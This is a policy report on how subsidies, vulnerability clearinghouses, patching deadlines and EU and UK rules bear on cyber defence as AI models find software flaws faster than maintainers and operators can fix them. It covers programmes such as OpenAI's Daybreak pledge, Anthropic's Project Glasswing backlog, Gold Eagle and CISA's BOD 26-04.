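| Payment to maintainers | Widely used open-source projects | Fixes, code reviews, routine upkeep | Past fixes still protect users, but new flaws build up |

Credits are easy for an AI company to give because it supplies its own product. Cash is more useful to a town that needs an engineer more than a model, but the town has to apply for the money and account for it. A free scan requires much less administration, which helps an organisation that has nobody to write an application. Prizes pay for inventions, so they do little directly for a utility that cannot install the tools it already has.

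### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

The largest company pledge is OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), announced on 3 September, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. It promises $1 billion in subsidised access to the company's security models, along with training and technical help. Priority goes to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and others with limited security resources. OpenAI started in the US and planned to extend the offer to partner countries. It wants recipients to use the $1 billion within six months, by about March 2027.

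The pledge is credit for OpenAI's own products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, so a utility cannot use it to hire an engineer or replace a pump controller. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had approval to use Daybreak in September. Split evenly among that many recipients, $1 billion would be $500,000 each, or more than $19,000 a week. Few small utilities could make good use of that much credit. Unless many more defenders join, much of the pledge will probably go unused or go to larger organisations.

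OpenAI has some experience of helping on a smaller scale. After attacks on US water systems in the summer, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, model access and technical assistance. By its account, teams reviewed code and system settings, developed patches and confirmed that they worked, without interrupting the water supply. It is also running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares warnings among thousands of US public bodies. The pilot combines model access with training and hands-on help. A week after the main pledge, OpenAI offered all verified US government bodies its Daybreak Blue tier at half the commercial price. Daybreak Red, the tier for more sensitive work, stayed at full price. The discount saves money for cities that already planned to buy access, but a town with no security budget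 still has to find the other half of the price.

Anthropic has promised smaller amounts. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August, again in credits. Grants go to organisations that help maintainers patch widely used projects, automate that work, or make software resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic had previously donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations. StateScoop reports a further $15 million programme for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, which California and Texas have joined.

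In October Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission. One of its two parts provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that already protect *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. This could address complaints from suppliers of such equipment that Anthropic had left them out, which Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported in May. The founding partners include the industrial specialists Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Rockwell Automation. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not say whether partners would get the models free or who would pay for the computing, so a utility might get better service from its supplier without getting a subsidy. Anthropic also says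 it has offered models and technical support to more than half of US states, according to *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026), but the number of offers does not show how many states have used them.

The Cyber Mission's second part is OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free, regular scans. Each report explains the flaws, shows how someone could exploit them and suggests fixes. Anthropic sends the reports without anyone checking them first, because human review was slowing the process down. According to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company's models found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months, and people had been able to review only about 6,000. OSS Scanner passes some of that checking on to maintainers, so a project with one volunteer may gain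 less than one with paid staff.

Anthropic's assessment is a good reason not to judge these programmes by the number of flaws they find. Project Glasswing, its scheme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos, uncovered many, but Anthropic wrote in October that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### What public programmes have bought

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year AI Cyber Challenge that awarded $29.5 million in prizes to teams that built systems to find and patch software flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not known about. An average task cost about $152, and the finalists agreed to publish their systems as open source so that others could build on them. The contest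 showed that automatic repair could be cheap, but it did not measure whether any hospital or utility became harder to attack.

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program is the main US example of cash support. In 2021 Congress provided $1 billion over four years for states that submitted a security plan. States had to pass at least 80% of the money to local governments and direct at least 25% to rural areas. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, the government had provided about $172 million to 33 states and territories for 839 projects by August 2024. That was less than a fifth of the total, nearly three years after the law passed. A subsidy that slow would miss most of the time between the release of a dangerous model and the arrival of an open-weight equivalent.

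The programme also asked recipients for a growing contribution, normally 10% of costs in the first year and 40% in the fourth. This gives states a reason to choose projects they value, but it works poorly for organisations with large external costs. With a 60% federal share, the invented utility would spend less than half of what is best for it and its customers together. The programme did not end the shortage either. In September 2026, *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat* (Jones, 2026) reported that state technology and security chiefs needed more money, people and training to protect water, energy and healthcare.

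The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US civilian networks, offers organisations free scans for weaknesses in their internet-facing systems and sends them regular reports. By August 2024 about 7,800 critical infrastructure organisations had enrolled. CISA says users typically reduce their risk and exposure by 40% within a year. This figure is closer to a measure of risk than a count of grants would be, but the scans check networks only from outside, and organisations that sign up may already have been planning improvements.

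Two newer efforts focus on water utilities. Project Watershed 250, which the Trump administration launched in Texas on 31 August 2026, connects under-resourced utilities with 13 companies that provide free security and AI tools for six months. *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that at least 12 states were then responding to suspected Iranian attacks on water systems. Officials plan to use the lessons from Texas in other states. The Water Watch Center, a partnership between the National Rural Water Association and the volunteer hackers of DEF CON Franklin, pays security firms to monitor and advise rural utilities. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) reports that the center was helping utilities in 26 states by November. Paying for a service especially suits these utilities because they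 usually have no security expert on staff.

Outside the US, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for the upkeep of open-source software that many others depend on. Between 2022 and the end of 2024, it invested more than €23 million in about 60 projects. The UK has paid for roughly 20 hours of expert help for some small charities and legal-aid firms, to help them meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed set of basic protections. The UK government says organisations with those protections make 92% fewer insurance claims. Claims are an unusually close measure of actual losses, but the figure covers all certified organisations, most of which received no subsidy. Careful organisations are also more likely to seek certification, so they might have made fewer claims anyway.

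| Programme | Promised | Awarded or delivered | Nearest thing to a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontline Defenders | $1 billion, mainly in credits | Before the pledge, an offer of up to $1 million after the water attacks | Patches for water systems, by OpenAI's account |
| Anthropic, several programmes | $35 million in credits and a $15 million government programme | $4 million in earlier donations | 29,000 possible flaws, about 6,000 of them reviewed |
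| DARPA, AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5 million | $29.5 million by August 2025 | 43 planted flaws patched in the final |
| US state and local grants | $1 billion | $172 million by August 2024 | 839 projects |
| CISA, free scanning | A service, with no fixed sum per user | About 7,800 infrastructure organisations by August 2024 | 40% less risk and exposure within a year, by CISA's account |
| Germany, Sovereign Tech Agency | Annual public budgets | More than €23 million by the end of 2024 | About 60 projects supported |

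None of these results shows how many successful attacks a programme prevented. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from a Washington research institute, finds that the strongest results for AI-based defence in general still come from controlled tests and pilots. A better evaluation would be fairly cheap. When more utilities apply than a programme can help, the sponsor could choose among them by lottery, then have an outside team test both groups before the programme and a year later. Serious breaches are rare, so the evaluators would probably have to compare how many dangerous flaws remain and how long repairs take.

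### Objections to subsidies

A subsidy can pay for work that would have happened anyway. If the invented utility receives $200,000 and then cancels the $50,000 it had planned to spend on security, the subsidy adds only $150,000 of security. Subsidising a well-run regional bank that was about to buy the same scans adds nothing. Sponsors can reduce this waste by requiring recipients to maintain their own spending and by favouring those with no security staff or budget. Some waste may be worth accepting if stricter checks would delay help by a year. In the utility example, the added $150,000 still prevents $540,000 in expected losses.

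Credits are harder to justify when they come without staff. Suppose a free scan gives a utility 300 possible flaws, and each takes two hours to check. One employee would need 15 weeks to find out which were real, before repairing any of them. Somebody also has to test each fix on equipment that has to keep running, and Sabin notes that it is unclear how Anthropic's partners will do this without disrupting utilities. Programmes that provide staff along with the model address part of the problem. Anthropic is also putting Mythos 5 into security products that show the user only a finished result, such as a suggested patch. These products require less skill and give a dishonest user less to misuse, but the utility still has to decide whether to install the patch.

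Dependence on one supplier is a problem even when the tools work well. A utility that builds its security routine around free OpenAI credits may face full prices after six months. It could also lose the tool, as Anthropic's customers did for a time under the US export controls of June 2026. The patches it had installed would keep working, but it would lose monitoring and new scans. A government could instead give utilities vouchers to spend with any approved supplier and require suppliers to deliver results in a format that others can read. A utility could also follow Hugging Face's advice and keep an open-weight model ready as a backup.

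The most political objection is that AI companies are subsidising protection against a danger they helped to create. They also gain customers by doing so. *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (Coker, 2026) reports that, a week before its pledge, OpenAI joined more than 100 other companies in a public letter urging AI developers to give defenders access and support. But a patched utility is safer whatever the donor's motives, and refusing the credits would not remove other developers' open-weight models.

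The objection applies much more strongly to letting the companies decide how much they owe and pay it in their own products. One alternative would be a cash levy on frontier developers, paid into a public fund that could pay for engineers, equipment or any supplier's models. The levy would be hard to collect from foreign developers, and governments would have to agree on how much of the damage to attribute to AI. But it would keep funding for protecting utilities separate from the companies' marketing.

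### Whom to help first

Subsidies do the most good per dollar where a small grant prevents a large loss that the recipient would not have prevented itself. If the invented utility had already spent $250,000, another $200,000 would reduce its expected losses by only $120,000. If it had spent $50,000, the same grant would reduce them by $600,000. Split among four similar utilities that had spent nothing and had no plans to, the grant would reduce their combined expected losses by $3.6 million. These figures assume that the first $50,000 halves the risk, but the pattern holds whenever each extra dollar reduces risk by less than the last. It favours giving basic protection to many neglected organisations before giving the best tools to a few strong ones.

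However, an organisation that has spent nothing may be unable to use a powerful model, so the kind of support has to differ too. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026), in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, propose stronger defences for large water utilities and hands-on help for small ones, with federal support for both. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggests a more general method in *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*. Developers would choose defenders by how securely they can use a model and how much others depend on them. Governments would add grants, training and free services for those that need help adopting it. For example, a company that manages security for 500 clinics might get the strongest model, while each clinic gets the company's service.

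CSIS and the theory of public goods support making open-source software a high priority for funding. One payment to a maintainer can produce a fix for every utility that uses the software, including those that never applied for a grant, although each utility still has to install it.

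## From finding flaws to installing fixes

After a grant has paid for a fix, somebody still has to install it on the hospital's computers. In 2026 AI made finding flaws far faster, but most of the later work still moved at a human pace, so the number of known but unrepaired flaws kept growing.

### From a possible flaw to a repaired machine

Suppose an AI model finds a possible flaw in a piece of open-source code inside the hospital's remote-access program. A security researcher has to reproduce the problem, judge whether an attacker could use it, and privately tell the *maintainer*, the person or team that looks after the code. The maintainer writes a patch, checks that it breaks nothing else and releases a new version. The hospital is still exposed, because the company that sells the remote-access program has to build the new code into its own product and release that before the hospital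 can test and install the update.

| Step | Who does it | Where AI helps | What takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | AI companies, researchers, software makers, attackers | Searching code for possible flaws | Very little |
| Validation | Security firms, maintainers | Reproducing flaws, spotting duplicates | Judging whether a flaw matters in practice |
| Disclosure | Whoever found the flaw, sometimes through a coordinator | Drafting the report | Reaching the maintainer and agreeing on a pace |
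| Writing a patch | Maintainer or software company | Drafting a candidate patch | Understanding the change well enough to accept it |
| Testing | Maintainer, then the customer | Writing and running tests | Trying the patch on the customer's own equipment |
| Release | Maintainer, then each company that uses the code | Finding affected products | Waiting for the previous company in the chain |
| Installation | Hospital or utility | Ranking updates, updating office computers | Finding a time when the system can stop |

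An AI company can search thousands of projects for flaws at once, but the later steps need somebody who knows the particular code or building.

### Project Glasswing's backlog

The best-documented example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In the first month, about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and since May has published counts for each step.

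| Open-source findings | 22 May, high or critical severity only | 22 May, all severities | 2 November, all severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | – | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | – | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

In the May figures, the model rated 6,202 of its 23,019 findings as high or critical severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed 1,587 as real flaws, but agreed that only 1,094 were high or critical. Aspen Digital's account gives 1,587 as the number of confirmed high- and critical-severity flaws, which is 493 too many. The 530 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers are not all among the 1,094, because they include about 175 that only the model had assessed.

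In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) gives the May totals for all severities, copied from the dashboard at the time. Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals. Between the two dates, the share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%. But Anthropic reported roughly 150 new flaws a week while maintainers fixed 23, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch nearly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460. The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

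More flaws have yet to be reported to maintainers. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers after outside review. Some of the remaining findings were duplicates or problems that a maintainer was unlikely to fix, both of which Anthropic counts as "true positives". Anthropic acknowledges that many real flaws are unreported because it and the firms lack the capacity. Another 3,225 reports went directly to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

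Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, found problems with Anthropic's figures when comparing the company's dashboard with its detailed public ledger in September. Garrity counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, compared with 421 on the dashboard (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity also notes that the lead developer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos and confirmed one as a vulnerability.

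The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in May, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic was asking readers to trust numbers without releasing the details. Anthropic has since published more. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it lowered three of its totals in November after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates. The exact counts are therefore somewhat doubtful, and the model's severity ratings are more doubtful. But Anthropic and its critics agree that maintainers have fixed only a small fraction of the flaws the models have found.

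### Why maintainers asked for fewer reports

By May several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow its disclosures to give them time to design patches. Many were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written reports from other people. Sorting these reports takes human time, which is hard to increase quickly. *Security Stagflation*, by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, blames the backlog for the closure of reporting programmes, including cURL's.

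High- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 when that average was calculated, so it probably reflects the easier fixes and will rise as they get to the harder ones.

Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used a less capable Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could do this largely because the people who received the findings controlled the code and were paid to work on it. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, which is why funding them matters so much.

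Anthropic's disclosure policy is meant to limit the burden. The company agrees on a pace with a project before sending it many findings, and includes a candidate patch when it has one, labelled with its origin. When it expanded Glasswing in June, Anthropic said it planned to shift its support steadily from finding flaws towards "disclosing, fixing, and deploying patched software".

Meanwhile, Anthropic is about to give maintainers less time to fix flaws. It now generally waits 90 days after reporting a flaw before publishing the details. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 days for the rest, with a possible 14-day extension if the maintainer is making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days.

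One argument for shorter deadlines is that other people are finding the same flaws, and some of them may be criminals. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Keeping a flaw secret protects users less when many people have tools that can find it. But if a volunteer cannot finish a patch in 30 days, the details may be published anyway, leaving the hospital with a publicly known flaw and no update to install.

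### How a patch helps attackers

Releasing a patch also reveals the flaw it fixes. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, use the changed lines to locate the flaw, and exploit it against organisations that have not installed the patch. Turning a patch into an attack used to take a skilled person a good deal of work, but attackers can now use AI to write exploits for newly discovered flaws within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

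Anthropic now generally withholds the details of a flaw for around 45 days after a patch is available, so that users can install the patch first. For flaws it reports from January 2027, it will generally wait 30 days before publishing the full technical details. Either delay makes an attacker's work harder, but attackers can still learn about the flaw from the patch itself. A hospital that takes six weeks to install an update is therefore in more danger during that time than it was before AI, even if its staff are no slower.

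Several sources measure how quickly attackers exploit flaws or how quickly defenders fix them. Mandiant, a security company, compares the dates of exploits and patches. The Zero Day Clock is a public dashboard that tracks how soon attacks follow disclosure. Verizon, a telecoms company, includes repair times for flaws on CISA's list of *known exploited vulnerabilities* in its annual study of data breaches. CISA adds a flaw to this list when it has evidence that attackers have exploited it.

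| Source | What it measures | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Average time by which patches lag behind exploits | 7 days |
| Zero Day Clock | Mean time from public disclosure of a flaw to its use in an attack | Under 1 day |
| Verizon | Median time from detecting a listed flaw to fully patching it | 43 days, up from 32 |
| Verizon | Share of listed flaws still open seven days after detection | 60–70% |
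| Verizon | Share of listed flaws that organisations fully fixed | 26%, down from 38% |

Mandiant published its figure in March 2026, and Aspen Digital reported the Zero Day Clock's figure in the summer. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* gives Verizon's median and the share of flaws fully fixed, both of which cover more than 13,000 organisations. The seven-day share comes from Security Point Break (2026), which notes that this share had changed little despite years of effort. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Saeed Abbasi (2026), a researcher at the security company Qualys, says the company supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records from four years of studies.

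Subtracting one day from 43 does not show how long a typical flaw leaves an organisation open to attack, because the two figures cover different flaws and one is a mean while the other is a median. The Zero Day Clock's mean also excludes flaws that attackers never use. The 43-day figure may understate how long fixes take. Organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of the listed flaws, so the median probably covers only those, and the others stayed open for longer.

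Verizon's data end in October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the surge in flaws found in 2026 cannot explain the rise from 32 to 43 days. Organisations were already falling behind. The median number of listed flaws an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16 in a year, and exploited flaws became the most common way into a network, at 31% of known entry points, up from 20%.

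Installing patches quickly can still prevent attacks, even though Mandiant's figure puts the exploit a week before the patch on average. Patching could not have protected an organisation hit in that week. But the first attackers are often few, and many more can follow once they can work out the attack from the patch. The attacks behind the rise that the NCSC reported in November 2026 all used weaknesses that were already known.

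### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The US government's main response to the backlog is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of flaws, checks them and passes them on. President Trump ordered its creation in June 2026, and it opened in mid-July under the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War, according to the White House (2026).

Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws found with the help of AI and focuses strongly on open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that anyone could submit one through VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Gold Eagle's software removes duplicates and helps check whether the flaws are real. AI and other automated tools then rank the reports for analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center, who can contact the makers of the affected software. An official told The Record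 that engineers from government and industry would also help with fixes (*Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*).

Aspen Digital found that the public accounts did not explain how the clearinghouse would set priorities. CISA's separate instructions to federal agencies give some idea of official thinking. They rank flaws by whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. On those criteria, a flaw in the hospital's remote-access program would come before a more serious one in a machine with no outside connection.

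The checked findings are meant to go to software makers, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. In July officials were still building a way to distribute the findings without leaks, because a database of unrepaired flaws would be extremely useful to an attacker.

There is little evidence of results. The White House's launch statement gave no figures, and a month later Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much value the programme would create. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told the outlet that the CERT Coordination Center had too few funded analysts for a programme of this size. She also urged the government to record a baseline, since otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

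Participation is voluntary, and most researchers will probably go on reporting flaws directly to the software's maintainers. Companies may also hesitate to tell the government about unfixed flaws. A former federal security chief said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies needed clearer legal protection. The law officials were relying on for that protection was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

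Gold Eagle seems most likely to help by telling a hospital or utility which few patches to install first. The government knows more than most software makers about whom criminals and foreign states are targeting. Help with separating real flaws from false ones is less urgent, because organisations have become much better at it. Ranking patches does not, however, give a utility more engineers to install them.

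### Work that AI cannot yet do for a utility

AI can already draft many patches, and in DARPA's contest automated systems repaired most of the planted flaws they found. Organisations can also install updates automatically overnight on ordinary office computers. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argue in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that the harder task is making sure patches work and installing them without causing problems. They think this is especially true of critical infrastructure, which is short of staff and relies on fragile systems that have to run all the time.

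A model might read a water utility's equipment list, work out that a pump's controller has the flaw and draft a plan for the update. An engineer then has to confirm which version is actually installed, ask the manufacturer whether the patch suits that configuration, and find a time when the pump can stop. If the utility has no spare controller to test on, the first test is on the working pump. Somebody may have to run the pump by hand during the update, check the water pressure afterwards and put the old software back if something goes wrong.

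Some equipment cannot be patched because the manufacturer built it for one site or no longer supports it. The utility can instead disconnect it from the internet or limit which computers may send it commands. Either step also protects the equipment against flaws that nobody has found yet, but an engineer who used to adjust a pump from home may have to drive to the site.

### The cost of hurrying

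Installing a patch can itself cause an outage. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

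Officials blamed hurried patching for only some of these outages. According to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to work on flaws that AI had found, and banks reportedly gave a similar explanation for theirs. Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported that Microsoft cited, in part, a failure during a server upgrade. The NSA's outage is therefore the clearest evidence that rushed patching can cause outages, but the whole cluster should not be counted as evidence of this. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials warned more generally that pressure to fix flaws quickly can lead to more downtime.

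A hypothetical hospital is deciding whether to test a patch before installing it. The untested patch has a 2% chance of stopping the patient-records system for a day, which would cost $200,000. Testing reduces that chance to 0.5%, saving $3,000 on average. But each day without the patch carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that would cost $3 million, so waiting costs $300 a day on average. Testing is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than ten days. If AI triples the daily chance of an attack, the limit falls to just over three days.

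The hospital can avoid part of this trade-off by installing the patch on a few lower-priority machines first and watching them for a few hours before updating the rest. That takes much less time than a full test and keeps a bad patch from stopping everything at once. This approach is harder for a utility with a single pump, which has no lower-priority machine to patch first.

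## Rules that require safer software and faster patching

A hospital that takes six weeks to install a patch puts its patients at risk as well as itself. Governments can set a deadline for installing the patch, or require the company that sells the hospital its remote-access program to make the program safer. They can also let the hospital and the company decide what to do, but hold them liable if an attack causes harm. Deadlines deal with existing flaws, while duties on software makers mainly reduce the number of flaws in future products.

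### How CISA sets patching deadlines

On 10 June 2026, CISA issued detailed deadlines to US federal civilian agencies in Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04. The directive binds the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large network of hospitals, but not private companies. CISA (2026) said one reason for the directive was that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack.

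An agency has to answer four questions about each flaw. Can strangers reach the affected system over a public network such as the internet? Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities? Can attackers reliably automate every step, from finding targets to breaking in? Would a successful attack give them total or only partial control of the software? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for each of the 16 combinations of answers.

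| System and flaw | Listed, total control | Listed, partial control | Not listed, total control | Not listed, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, attack can be automated | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days | 3 days | 14 days |
| Exposed, attack cannot be automated | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not exposed, attack can be automated | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days | 60 days | 60 days |
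| Not exposed, attack cannot be automated | 14 days | 14 days | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade |

If a veterans' hospital finds a flaw in its remote-access program that would let attackers take total control automatically, it has three days to fix it, even if nobody has seen an attack yet. Taking the program off the internet extends the limit to 60 days. If CISA then adds the flaw to its list, the limit goes back to three days and the hospital must also check for intruders, because a patch does not remove an attacker who is already inside. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, CISA's guidance gives agencies 24 hours from the listing to preserve evidence and 72 hours to report what they found.

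The directive also lets agencies postpone fixing many flaws, so staff could concentrate on the most urgent ones. CISA found that, at one large agency, 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

Other agencies may find the deadlines harder to meet. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, wrote on LinkedIn that three-day deadlines would be frequent and that he doubted more than a hundred agencies could meet them. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and noted that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch. Agencies also need to know how each flaw behaves. Garrity reports in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s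 Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA had published the necessary ratings for only 45.8% of catalogued flaws, though Garrity's employer sells such ratings.

Sistany (2026) argues in *After Cheap Discovery* that CISA chose exposure, automation and past exploitation as criteria when finding flaws took scarce expertise. All three indicate how likely somebody else is to find and use a flaw. They put a serious design error in an internal system at the bottom of the queue, although AI now makes such errors easier to find. Attackers can also read the criteria and work out which flaws agencies are likely to have left open. But an attacker usually has to get into the network before reaching an internal system, so fixing the exposed systems first is still sensible when staff cannot fix everything.

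Agencies must follow the new deadlines in every case from 7 December 2026, so there are no results yet. CISA has already set similarly short deadlines for individual flaws. In late October it gave agencies only days to fix critical flaws that hackers were already exploiting in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, according to Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026).

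### What earlier deadlines achieved

The best evidence on deadlines comes from CISA's *BOD 22-01*, which created the list of exploited flaws in November 2021. It normally gave agencies two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if the flaw's official identifier dated from before 2021. It allowed no waivers and required agencies to take a system off the network if they could not fix it in time. A separate 2019 directive covered serious flaws in systems that face the internet. BOD 26-04 replaces both directives. It shortens the deadline for the most dangerous listed flaws, keeps two weeks for other listed flaws, and adds deadlines for flaws that nobody is known to have exploited.

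*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) compares federal agencies with other organisations, using scans of more than a million organisations by the security company Bitsight. Agencies fixed 63% more of the listed flaws by CISA's deadlines than the others did, a gap of about 15 percentage points on average. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% in time and the others 34.2%. The scans covered only about a fifth of the listed flaws, and only on internet-facing systems.

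CISA reported in 2023 that the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at federal agencies, and by 31% among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used its free scans. The second group had access to the same list but no duty to follow it, so the larger fall at federal agencies is some evidence that the duty made a difference. But the two groups may also have had different budgets and starting points, and CISA was assessing its own programme.

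Deadlines therefore probably made repair faster, even though SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies faced no penalty for missing them. Agencies still fell well short of full compliance. If they missed almost half of their one-week deadlines for critical flaws, many will probably miss a three-day deadline. Neither comparison measured whether faster patching led to fewer break-ins.

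### Duties on operators in the EU and UK

The EU's NIS2 directive covers far more organisations than CISA's orders but is less specific. It applies to most medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including health, energy, water and digital services. They must take "appropriate" measures against cyber risk, including handling vulnerabilities, checking suppliers and planning for disruption. They have to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be personally liable for failures. Fines for organisations the directive classes as essential can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

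In the UK, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, to take appropriate and proportionate security measures. Operators must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach £17 million. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend these rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and would require an initial incident report within 24 hours. A separate law has banned shared default passwords on consumer devices since April 2024 and requires makers to state how long they will provide security updates. It does not cover software sold only to hospitals.

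Neither NIS2 nor the UK regulations give a hospital a fixed number of days to install a patch. The closest British equivalent to a fixed deadline is in the Cyber Essentials certification scheme, which requires organisations to install updates for high-risk and critical flaws within 14 days. The scheme is voluntary for most organisations, though some government contracts require it. A general duty with no deadline suits a hospital that cannot stop its equipment on a particular day, but the hospital may learn only after an attack that its regulator considered a six-week delay too long.

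### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places duties on companies that make software and devices. It covers products sold in the EU that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or network, which would include the hospital's remote-access program. It does not cover medical devices or cars, which have their own rules, or most purely online services.

The Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then design products to limit the ways attackers can get in, ship them with secure settings and sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must list the main software components, fix flaws without delay and provide free security updates for at least five years, unless customers are likely to use the product for less time. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, but some, such as makers of firewalls, need an outside assessor.

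In December 2026 makers must meet only the reporting duties, which began on 11 September. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that these duties also cover products already on the market. According to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, they continue after a maker stops supporting a product, although makers do not have to search their old products for flaws.

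A maker that breaks the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the clause that brought the reporting duties forward does not mention the article on fines, so fines for late reports appear to start only in December 2027.

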